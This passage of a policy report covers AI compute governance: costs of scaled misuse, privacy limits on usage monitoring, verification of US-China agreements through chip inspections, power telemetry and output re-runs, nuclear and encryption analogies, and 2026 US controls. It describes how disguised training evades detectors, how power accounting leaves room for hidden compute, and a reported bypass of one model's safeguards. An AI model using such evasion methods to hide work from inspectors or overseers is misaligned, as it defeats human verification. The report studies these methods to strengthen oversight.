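|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a known pathogen | One copy, briefly | Almost nothing |
| An attack on one weakly defended network | One or a few copies | Almost nothing |
| Attacks on 100,000 businesses | Very many runs | Raise the cost and slow the attacks |
| Invention of a new weapon | Possibly thousands of copies | Delay the discovery |
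| Surveillance of a whole population | Grows with the number of people watched | Reduce how many people the state can watch, or how closely |
| Replacement of soldiers and officials with AI | Grows with the number of jobs | Keep the ruler dependent on people for longer |
| AI-driven research | Thousands of copies or more, plus experiments | Slow the research |

The dividing line depends on cost. AISI put the cost of a long attempt on its simulated network at $46. At that rate, one attempt on each of 100,000 networks would cost $4.6 million, not much less than the Navier–Stokes effort. The cheapest model in AISI's comparison cost $1.19 an attempt, which would bring the total down to about $119,000, an amount a criminal group could afford. That model may succeed less often, and real networks differ from the simulated one.

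So far there is little sign that cheap hacking has affected most individuals. Epoch AI's polls detected no increase between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the second poll came too early to capture most of the rise in attacks that British officials have reported since September.

A new weapon is a special case because finding a design can take far more computing power than using it. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, and now anyone can read it. Finding a design for a new pathogen might likewise take thousands of agents, but the result might fit in a single file. Limits on scale could delay the discovery, but they would not stop people from copying the file afterwards.

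A capable model may also need less scale than the table suggests. Ord points out that someone can use 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks without raising the total bill much. In Ord's example, a model comparable to GPT-4 trains on about 10¹³ tokens. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes are about 1% of that, so a provider that looked only at yearly totals could overlook a very large effort on a single problem.

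As methods improve, some harms that now require a large amount of compute will no longer require it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a project that needs 37,000 H100s today will need about 1,400 in three years. Mass surveillance would also need less compute, because the number of people to watch hardly changes. Limits on scale should stay useful longest where the danger comes from having more AI than a rival, since better methods help both sides.

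### The cost to privacy and ordinary business

Counting how much AI a customer uses is much less intrusive than reading what the customer asks. A provider can report that a company used 30,000 chips for four days without revealing what it asked. But the total itself may be a trade secret, because a competitor could infer from a sudden rise that the company is about to launch a product.

Counting how many agents are running does not show whether they are designing a drug or a poison. To find out, a person or software has to inspect the content of their work. Catching harms that take only one answer from an AI also requires inspecting content, so the harms that limits on scale handle worst call for the most intrusive monitoring.

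Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and finds it unclear whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow monitoring detailed enough to be effective. A single request can also involve four countries: the user's, the provider's, the chip designer's and the data centre's. Some of their governments may demand records that others forbid the provider to hand over. But many countries have no large AI developers to regulate, so rules about use are almost the only AI rules they can enforce.

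Customers already object to having their data kept. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days, but approved customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable models among several possible reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Axios points out that the dispute over Navier–Stokes may leave researchers wondering whether they can safely use a leading laboratory's tools on unpublished discoveries. They would have more to worry about if auditors or officials could also read their work.

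Dean and Larsen suggest a compromise for customers whose data the provider does not keep. The provider would log the chip type, the time, the model and the number of tokens, but not the conversation. These logs would be enough to enforce a limit on scale, but an auditor could not use them to check what the agents were doing. A developer could also disguise its own research as the work of such a customer unless the auditor could confirm that the customer existed.

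Limits on the number of copies would also affect harmless work. With demand already growing faster than supply, a firm that needed 10,000 agents to test new medicines could lose out to one with better lawyers or an older licence. A high threshold would exempt nearly all small businesses, and advance approval could help large users with regular needs. Advance approval would be less useful to a hospital network that suddenly needed thousands of agents during an epidemic, so a licensing system would need a way to grant emergency requests within hours.

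## Engineering tests: verifying agreements once powerful models exist

A government can make cloud companies in its own country report who is running thousands of copies of a model, but it has no such power over a rival state. If two rivals promise restraint, each will want hard-to-fake evidence that the other is keeping its word. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published tests of several methods that could supply this evidence.

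### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose that the United States and China sign an agreement after both have transformative AI. It could contain four promises:

| Promise | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|
| No training above a limit | Which chips are training a model, and how much computation they have done |
| Only approved models running | That the declared outputs come from an approved model, and that no other model is using the chips |
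| A capped share of computing power for AI research | What the running models are working on |
| No hidden sites | That too few chips remain outside the declared sites to matter |

An agreement made before anyone has built a dangerous model needs fewer checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed within the limit could not quickly complete a banned training run. People could keep running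 existing models.

These limits are low. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap training, and the three besides this one set the cap at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. But as training methods improve, even a low cap allows more capable models. If methods improve threefold a year, 10²⁴ operations were enough by spring 2026 to train a model as good as R1. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, including work on better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect it.

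Both bans become harder to enforce after transformative AI arrives. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. Destroying the model would not be enough, because its owner cannot prove that every copy is gone. Governments also learn less from interviewing researchers when AI does much of the research.

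### One inspection, step by step

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the operator claims, and that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether at a declared site or elsewhere. Take a declared site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts. An inspection might go like this:

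1. Count the chips. The operator provides a list of every chip and a log of the work it has done. Inspectors compare the list with sales records, check a random sample of the racks, and install tamper-proof cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed.
2. Measure power and network traffic. The inspectors' own meters record how much electricity the site uses, and devices on the cables between chips, called network taps, record how the chips communicate. If the site draws 13 megawatts, the operator has to explain the extra three.
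3. Re-run some of the work. Inspectors choose pieces of the declared work at random and repeat them on a small cluster that both sides have secured. If the results don't match, the log is wrong.
4. Read the chips' signed reports. Chips with suitable security features can attest to what they have been running, which fills gaps between the samples.
5. Switch off what nobody can check. If inspectors cannot account for some of the chips, the operator powers them down and the inspectors confirm that they stay off. As a last resort, they can have the whole site shut down.

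A larger site does not need more random checks to detect the same rate of falsification. If a fraction f of the records is false, and a check always exposes a false record, then n checks miss every false record with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A 95% chance of catching the operator therefore takes 299 checks if 1% of the records are false, and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

Most of these steps work on existing chips. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add power sensors and network taps to today's data centres, though someone still has to design or identify suitable devices. Ben Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also combines inspectors and cameras with monitoring devices outside the chip, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Only three of the eight proposals include re-running declared work.

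The signed reports are the main exception. Current chips can sign only limited reports, and inspectors may not trust the company that designed the chip. China, for example, has little reason to believe a report from an American chip about an American data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips before the reports are reliable.

Aarne and Petrie want to attach secure processors, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), to AI chips to reduce the need to trust the chips themselves. Each processor sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure and checks the data entering and leaving the chip against agreed rules. Engineers from both countries could examine its design, which is much simpler than an AI chip's. The parties could also load new rules after installation, so a device installed before transformative AI arrives could enforce an agreement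 written later. Basic versions might fit existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Baker and colleagues list analyzing the intercepted data as an unsolved problem.

### Telling training from other work

In each training step, the chips compute, exchange results and update the model's weights, so training leaves a physical trace in the regular rise and fall of their power use. Inference does not update the weights.

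The cheapest tests use readings that Nvidia chips already produce. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and similar figures once a second on nine chip models, collecting about 117 chip-hours of data from 1,404 runs. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then trained their classifier to recognise them. Collecting the readings does not slow the chip or reveal the model, but the readings pass through software that the owner controls, so inspectors could trust them only if special hardware protected them from tampering.

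A probe clamped around a chip's power cables avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspectors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used one on an H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and another 680 in which they disguised the training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe and chip but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned the pattern of the permitted work and flagged anything different.

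Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be a big job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single power meter on the whole building could be enough. A large training run alternates between computing and communicating in a cycle that repeats about once a second, and the detection software follows that rhythm even when it drifts. The data came from a simulation, so nobody knows yet how well this works in a real data centre.

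| Test | Equipment | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip itself | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes caught, after a median of 3 seconds |
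| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Simulated meter on a building | At least 96% of runs caught within five minutes | At least 87% caught within a day |

Hiding a training run also makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The only disguise that worked against the simulated building meter required 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result in small experiments. A cheat who escaped detection this way would therefore need two to nearly four times as many chips or as much time.

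False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than these accuracy figures suggest. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would have about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large training run should set off the monitors on many chips at once. The simulated building meter was set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day of observation, or about one false alarm every three years at a single site.

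All this evidence comes from small experiments or simulations. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than the training in these tests, because it involves long periods of running the model between updates. Researchers have found ways to defeat or weaken several kinds of check, so inspectors should not rely on any single one.

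None of these methods can enforce a cap on research, because power readings are much the same whether a model is serving customers or running research agents. Inspectors would have to examine what the model was working on, and that is what companies and governments will be least willing to show them.

### Checking which model ran, and what else did

Checking work by re-running it is complicated because a model can give different answers to the same question even when its software makes no random choices. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a large model produced 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts at one prompt. This happens because chips round off numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions.

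Karvonen and colleagues found a way to check answers despite this. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where gᵢ is random noise and T, the temperature, controls how much the noise matters. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the operator and the inspectors agree on the seed, inspectors can reproduce the noise and work out which token they would have picked. They then measure how far the operator's token falls short of it. Rounding causes a few small differences, while a different model causes many.

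In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the declared model from a compressed version of it almost perfectly, so a completely different model should be easier to spot. The check adds no overhead for the operator, and inspectors can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the operator could generate it.

There are two other ways to check the output. *EigenAI* (2026) describes software that removes the variation, so that honest re-runs on the same type of chip match bit for bit, but both sides must use the same set-up. Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation was correct without any re-run, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation that one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

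Businesses also have reasons to want such checks. When Moonshot AI tested providers of its Kimi K2 model, some providers' versions matched the reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on one measure of how the model used tools. Commercial demand could therefore improve the methods well before any treaty needs them.

Matching outputs show that the declared work took place. They don't show that the site did nothing else. A power meter seems like a natural way to find out, since every operation takes energy, but the energy per operation varies with the format of the numbers and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a perfect power reading would fail to rule out. They express it as a share β (beta) of what the chip could do at full speed:

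β = min[ h × (r₁ − r₀)/c + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between r₀ and r₁ of energy, and a hidden one uses at least c. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power use, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work could run than the declared work. The limit on hidden work is the smaller of the two expressions separated by the comma. The first is the most hidden work the energy reading allows, and the second is the most that fits into the chip's spare time.

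On an A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100, r₁ was 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), r₀ was 1.10 and c was 0.51. With b at about 0.26 and γ at 2, both expressions come to 1.16 when h is 0.42. So in the worst case, the meter could miss more hidden work than the chip could do in declared work at full speed. Real AI work often reaches about 40% of a chip's top speed, which is close to the worst-case h of 0.42.

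The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that could hide at least 0.41. Letting inspectors re-run the declared work under the conditions they observed, together with other restrictions, lowered the upper bound to 0.059.

If that best figure also held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the meter could still miss the equivalent of 5,900 of them running at full speed. That would be enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about two days, or 10²⁶ in six and a half months. Power accounting could help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations if other checks caught a hidden run within a few months. It could not enforce the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. Enforcing that limit would depend on recognising the training itself.

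### Finding sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. They ask how each problem changes as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

Monitoring declared sites is the method least weakened as violations come to require fewer chips. Inspectors check each chip individually, so it matters less whether a violation takes 10,000 chips or 100, although enforcement costs more as more actors become able to cheat. Tracking new chips also remains effective while so few companies can make them, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Secret chip factories might eventually become possible, but they would still be larger and easier to find than places to hide chips.

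The search for hidden sites fails first. Data centres stand out from the air mainly because of their cooling equipment, and small ones use the same equipment as ordinary buildings:

| H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month |
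| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the site fits into a 12-metre container | 9.5 months |

Satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten take this figure from a test by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The sample is tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners weren't trying to hide these sites. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

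Electricity records are similarly weak at identifying small data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to inspect. But an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other commercial buildings use about as much as the smallest of these.

Given these figures, the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would be hard to verify even if governments adopt it before dangerous models exist. A hidden site of 1,000 H100s is too small for satellites to find reliably but could break the ban's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month, though it would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶. An agreement about the largest training runs is therefore much easier to verify than one about a fixed capability. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their verification methods to cases where thousands of chips are used for several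 months.

Waiting also makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI sites probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them as they recognise what is at stake. Inspectors under a 2030 agreement might have to find sites that a 2027 agreement would have prevented. A chip register would make this less of a problem, because any registered chip that later disappeared would give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

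### AI as inspector and as cheat

If an agreement comes after transformative AI, both sides will have very capable AI to help them comply or cheat. Inspectors could use it to search satellite images, sales records and building permits together, or to find flaws in monitoring software before a cheater does. To check compliance with the cap on research, a model running on a jointly secured cluster could read an operator's confidential logs and report only whether the research share was within the limit. But both governments would have to trust that model, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it.

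A cheat could use AI to invent disguises and test them against a copy of the detector. Rahman and Tajdari's five-round experiment was a small, human-run version of this contest. Their final classifier caught 95.2% of previously unseen disguises on average, excluding those designed with knowledge of the classifier. But it caught less than 90% in five of the 20 families of disguise, and a capable AI might quickly find more families that are as hard to catch.

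AI would also reduce the number of people a secret project needs, which would make whistleblower programmes and interviews less effective. Governments could introduce these checks sooner than any others, but Baker and colleagues say their value depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Any one of 2,000 engineers might reveal a secret project, but if AI agents do nearly all the work, the project may need only a dozen trusted people.

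Inspectors have some advantages that better AI will not remove. Training still takes energy, and in each step, calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations as running the model. Inspectors can also keep their recordings and reanalyze them whenever their methods improve, so a cheat has to fool every detector they might apply in later years. But a state that expected to be caught three years later might still cheat if it thought it could win by then.

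On balance, advanced AI probably makes declared sites easier to check, since inspectors there have physical access and plenty of data. Outside those sites, it probably helps cheaters, because better methods reduce the number of chips they have to hide.

### Whether rivals would accept inspections

Since most AI chips are in the United States, most inspections under a mutual agreement would take place in American data centres, whose owners have valuable secrets to protect. Sensors could expose those secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover a model's design. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the sensors closely and analyse the data in ways that keep it confidential. If a monitoring device can also shut chips down, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

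Some researchers are looking for checks that both the US and China could accept. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues argue that verification could make more cooperation possible on risks that cross borders. They acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

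Official talks have not reached the question of verification. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026 led to plans for government talks on AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that only Beijing had announced the talks as a formal outcome. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees encouraging signs that the two countries are converging on the importance of AI safety, though they could agree on that and still refuse to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

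*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Throttling would mainly mean restricting China's access to chips, and the threat should carry some weight while Huawei's output is so small.

However, the threat would be of little use in a crisis that lasted a few months, because chip restrictions take a year or more to affect models. It would also weaken as China's own chip industry grew. And it works only if the United States is willing to relax the restrictions in return for a deal, which would give China chips that it would keep if the deal collapsed.

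American policy does not yet follow this plan. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, and predicts something in between. If Washington relaxes the controls in exchange for unrelated trade concessions, it will have less to offer for an agreement on AI. In November, shortly before another meeting between Trump and Xi, the Commerce Department issued a new rule. It gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*). That discretion makes it easier to adjust the pressure during negotiations, but harder for China to believe that a concession will last.

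The United States could make the threat more effective by offering to sell China chips with jointly vetted monitoring devices and accepting the same devices on its own chips. China would get computing power it cannot easily make itself, and inspectors would get access to much of the new capacity in both countries. Huawei's chips and those China already has would need separate arrangements.

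## Case histories: nuclear weapons, encryption software and United States policy in 2026

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case in which governments kept controlling a physical input long after the first bomb was built. The idea of offering rivals a dangerous technology in return for inspections is almost as old as the bomb. Encryption software is the opposite case, because anyone can copy it and any computer can run it. In 2026 the United States tried to control AI by restricting both chips, which are a physical input, and models, which are software.

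### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. A bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the rare form uranium-235. Producing it takes mines and large plants, so it has a similar role in this history to that of chips in AI.

From 1944 the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because it seemed to have little good ore. The Soviet Union took four years. Its teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia later supplied more.

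The need for plutonium held the Soviet Union back. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Soviet Union still needed four years to find the uranium, build a reactor and make enough plutonium. The historian David Holloway estimated that without spies it would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, so the theft saved only two or three years. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has a much shorter wait, because chips to run a few copies are easy to rent.

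The nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and its leaders rejected a preventive war. This is weak evidence about AI, since an atomic bomb cannot help design a better one.

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous step in nuclear production, starting with the mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the UN never adopted it.

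The Baruch Plan is the best example from nuclear history in support of the deadline argument. No later proposal for international ownership came as close to adoption, and once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, there was much less to bargain over. But the Soviet programme was already under way in 1946, and Stalin might have rejected any plan that opened Soviet territory to inspectors.

### Nuclear controls after 1949

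The controls that governments did adopt came much later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, 12 years after the first bomb, to promote civilian nuclear power and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. It recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let IAEA inspectors account for their fissile material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

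By the late 1960s, a competent team could work out how to build a nuclear bomb. In an American government experiment that began in 1964, a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secret documents produced a credible design in under three years. But they lacked plutonium, and governments could still restrict access to it. In 1976, for example, American pressure led South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

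In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine do. Controls on material are only part of the reason. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's protection instead, or decided that a bomb would cost too much or make them less safe. These causes are hard to separate in the South Korean case, where Washington's threats worked partly because South Korea depended on American troops.

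The controls also failed several times. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Israel never joined the treaty and built its weapons with the help of a French reactor. Pakistan used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

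The controls also did not limit the arsenals of states that already had nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads kept growing after 1970 and peaked at about 70,000 in 1986.

Better methods also reduced the size of the plant a country needs. A bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the measure engineers use for enrichment. The old method, gaseous diffusion, used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, whereas modern centrifuges use about 50. Enriching that much uranium over a year would take an average of 1.4 megawatts with diffusion and about 30 kilowatts with centrifuges, so plants became far easier to hide.

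Even so, governments still treat fissile material as the main obstacle. In June 2025, 80 years after the first nuclear weapon, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% at the time, close to weapons grade.

### Why the limits on encryption gave way

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all but adds almost no delay for the user. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. It routinely allowed companies to export mass-market software only if the keys were limited to about 40 bits, which gives roughly a trillion possible values.

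In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for strong encryption. People soon copied it to computers abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Because US export rules did not cover printed books, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version into a computer.

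Meanwhile the permitted keys became too weak to be useful. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary computers. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in under three days. Foreign companies were selling stronger encryption, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The same year a federal appeals court ruled that source code could be protected speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most buyers after a single review.

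The government had also tried a hardware control. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials kept a copy of each key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to block the officials' access. The larger problem was that nobody needed the chip, since software on an ordinary computer could encrypt just as well.

The export limits had some effect while they lasted. Most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and for several years the version sold abroad was often weak. This may have helped intelligence agencies, but it left a security problem that remained after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using leftover export-grade keys.

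### What AI shares with each case

The Washington think tank CEPA reports that the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, regards the encryption limits as a cautionary tale for export controls on open-source technology such as AI. The comparison fits published model weights well, but it fits the chips that run them much less well.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption software | AI |
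|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a copied design or file | None without fissile material | Full use on any computer | A few copies on a few chips; many copies need many chips |
| Makers of the physical input | A few countries | Any computer maker | A few firms |
| Reduction in the input needed | About 50-fold over decades (electricity for enrichment) | Very little needed from the start | 3- to 60-fold a year (computation for training) |
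| Civilian demand for the input | Limited, and mostly for low-enriched uranium | Universal | Very large and growing |
| Life of the input | Thousands of years for plutonium | Does not matter | A few years before newer chips outclass it |

AI resembles encryption when a few copies of a model are enough to do harm, and nuclear weapons when a project needs tens of thousands of chips. As methods improve, more uses of AI come to resemble encryption.

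The speed of that change is the biggest weakness of the nuclear analogy. Nuclear inspectors had decades to learn from their failures while the amount of material in a bomb stayed much the same, but chip inspectors would have to detect smaller amounts of computing power every year. Civilian use is another weakness, because the chips that serve ordinary customers can also do dangerous research, whereas power reactors can run on uranium that would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

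Chips lose value quickly. A state that stole or hoarded plutonium in 1970 still has it, whereas chips hoarded in 2026 will be a small part of the world's computing power within a few years. Anyone who wants to keep up with the frontier has to keep buying chips, and the seller can attach new conditions each time.

Restrictions on selling chips also avoid most of the legal problems that come with regulating model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution and recommends that any licensing system protect free speech either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

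### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

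The government acted through an export control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person. The government thus treated the use of a model on an American company's computers as an export, even though no files were transferred.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

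Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government gave it no detailed written reasons. But if the tests are right, the order kept very little from attackers. It did put pressure on Anthropic, which trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

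OpenAI also faced restrictions during the same weeks. On 26 June it confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes the restriction as temporary. Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

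An executive order in June had already set up a framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is officially voluntary, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only" and reports that officials finalised the details in early August but did not publish them. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the vetting has prevented any harm.

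These measures could work within hours because one company controlled the servers that held the weights. Developers lose that control when they publish a model's weights, as Khawam notes, so the government could not have switched off GLM-5.2, which came out the same month.

### The November rule on remote access

Older American export controls restricted where a buyer could send a chip, but left a gap. A Chinese company could rent the same chip in another country and use it over the internet. On 19 November a new rule took effect to close that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.)

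Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the rule's main licence requirement. Anyone, anywhere in the world, needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

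Suppose a Japanese data-centre operator orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a firm in Beijing. A seller who knows of the plan needs a licence. If the operator buys the chips for Japanese customers and later decides to rent them to the Beijing firm, the licence requirement also covers the change of use, even if the chips have changed hands since the original sale.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, added up over all the chips. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which comes to about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of that size could do the following:

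| Task | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁴ operations | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Training run of 10²⁵ operations | About a year |
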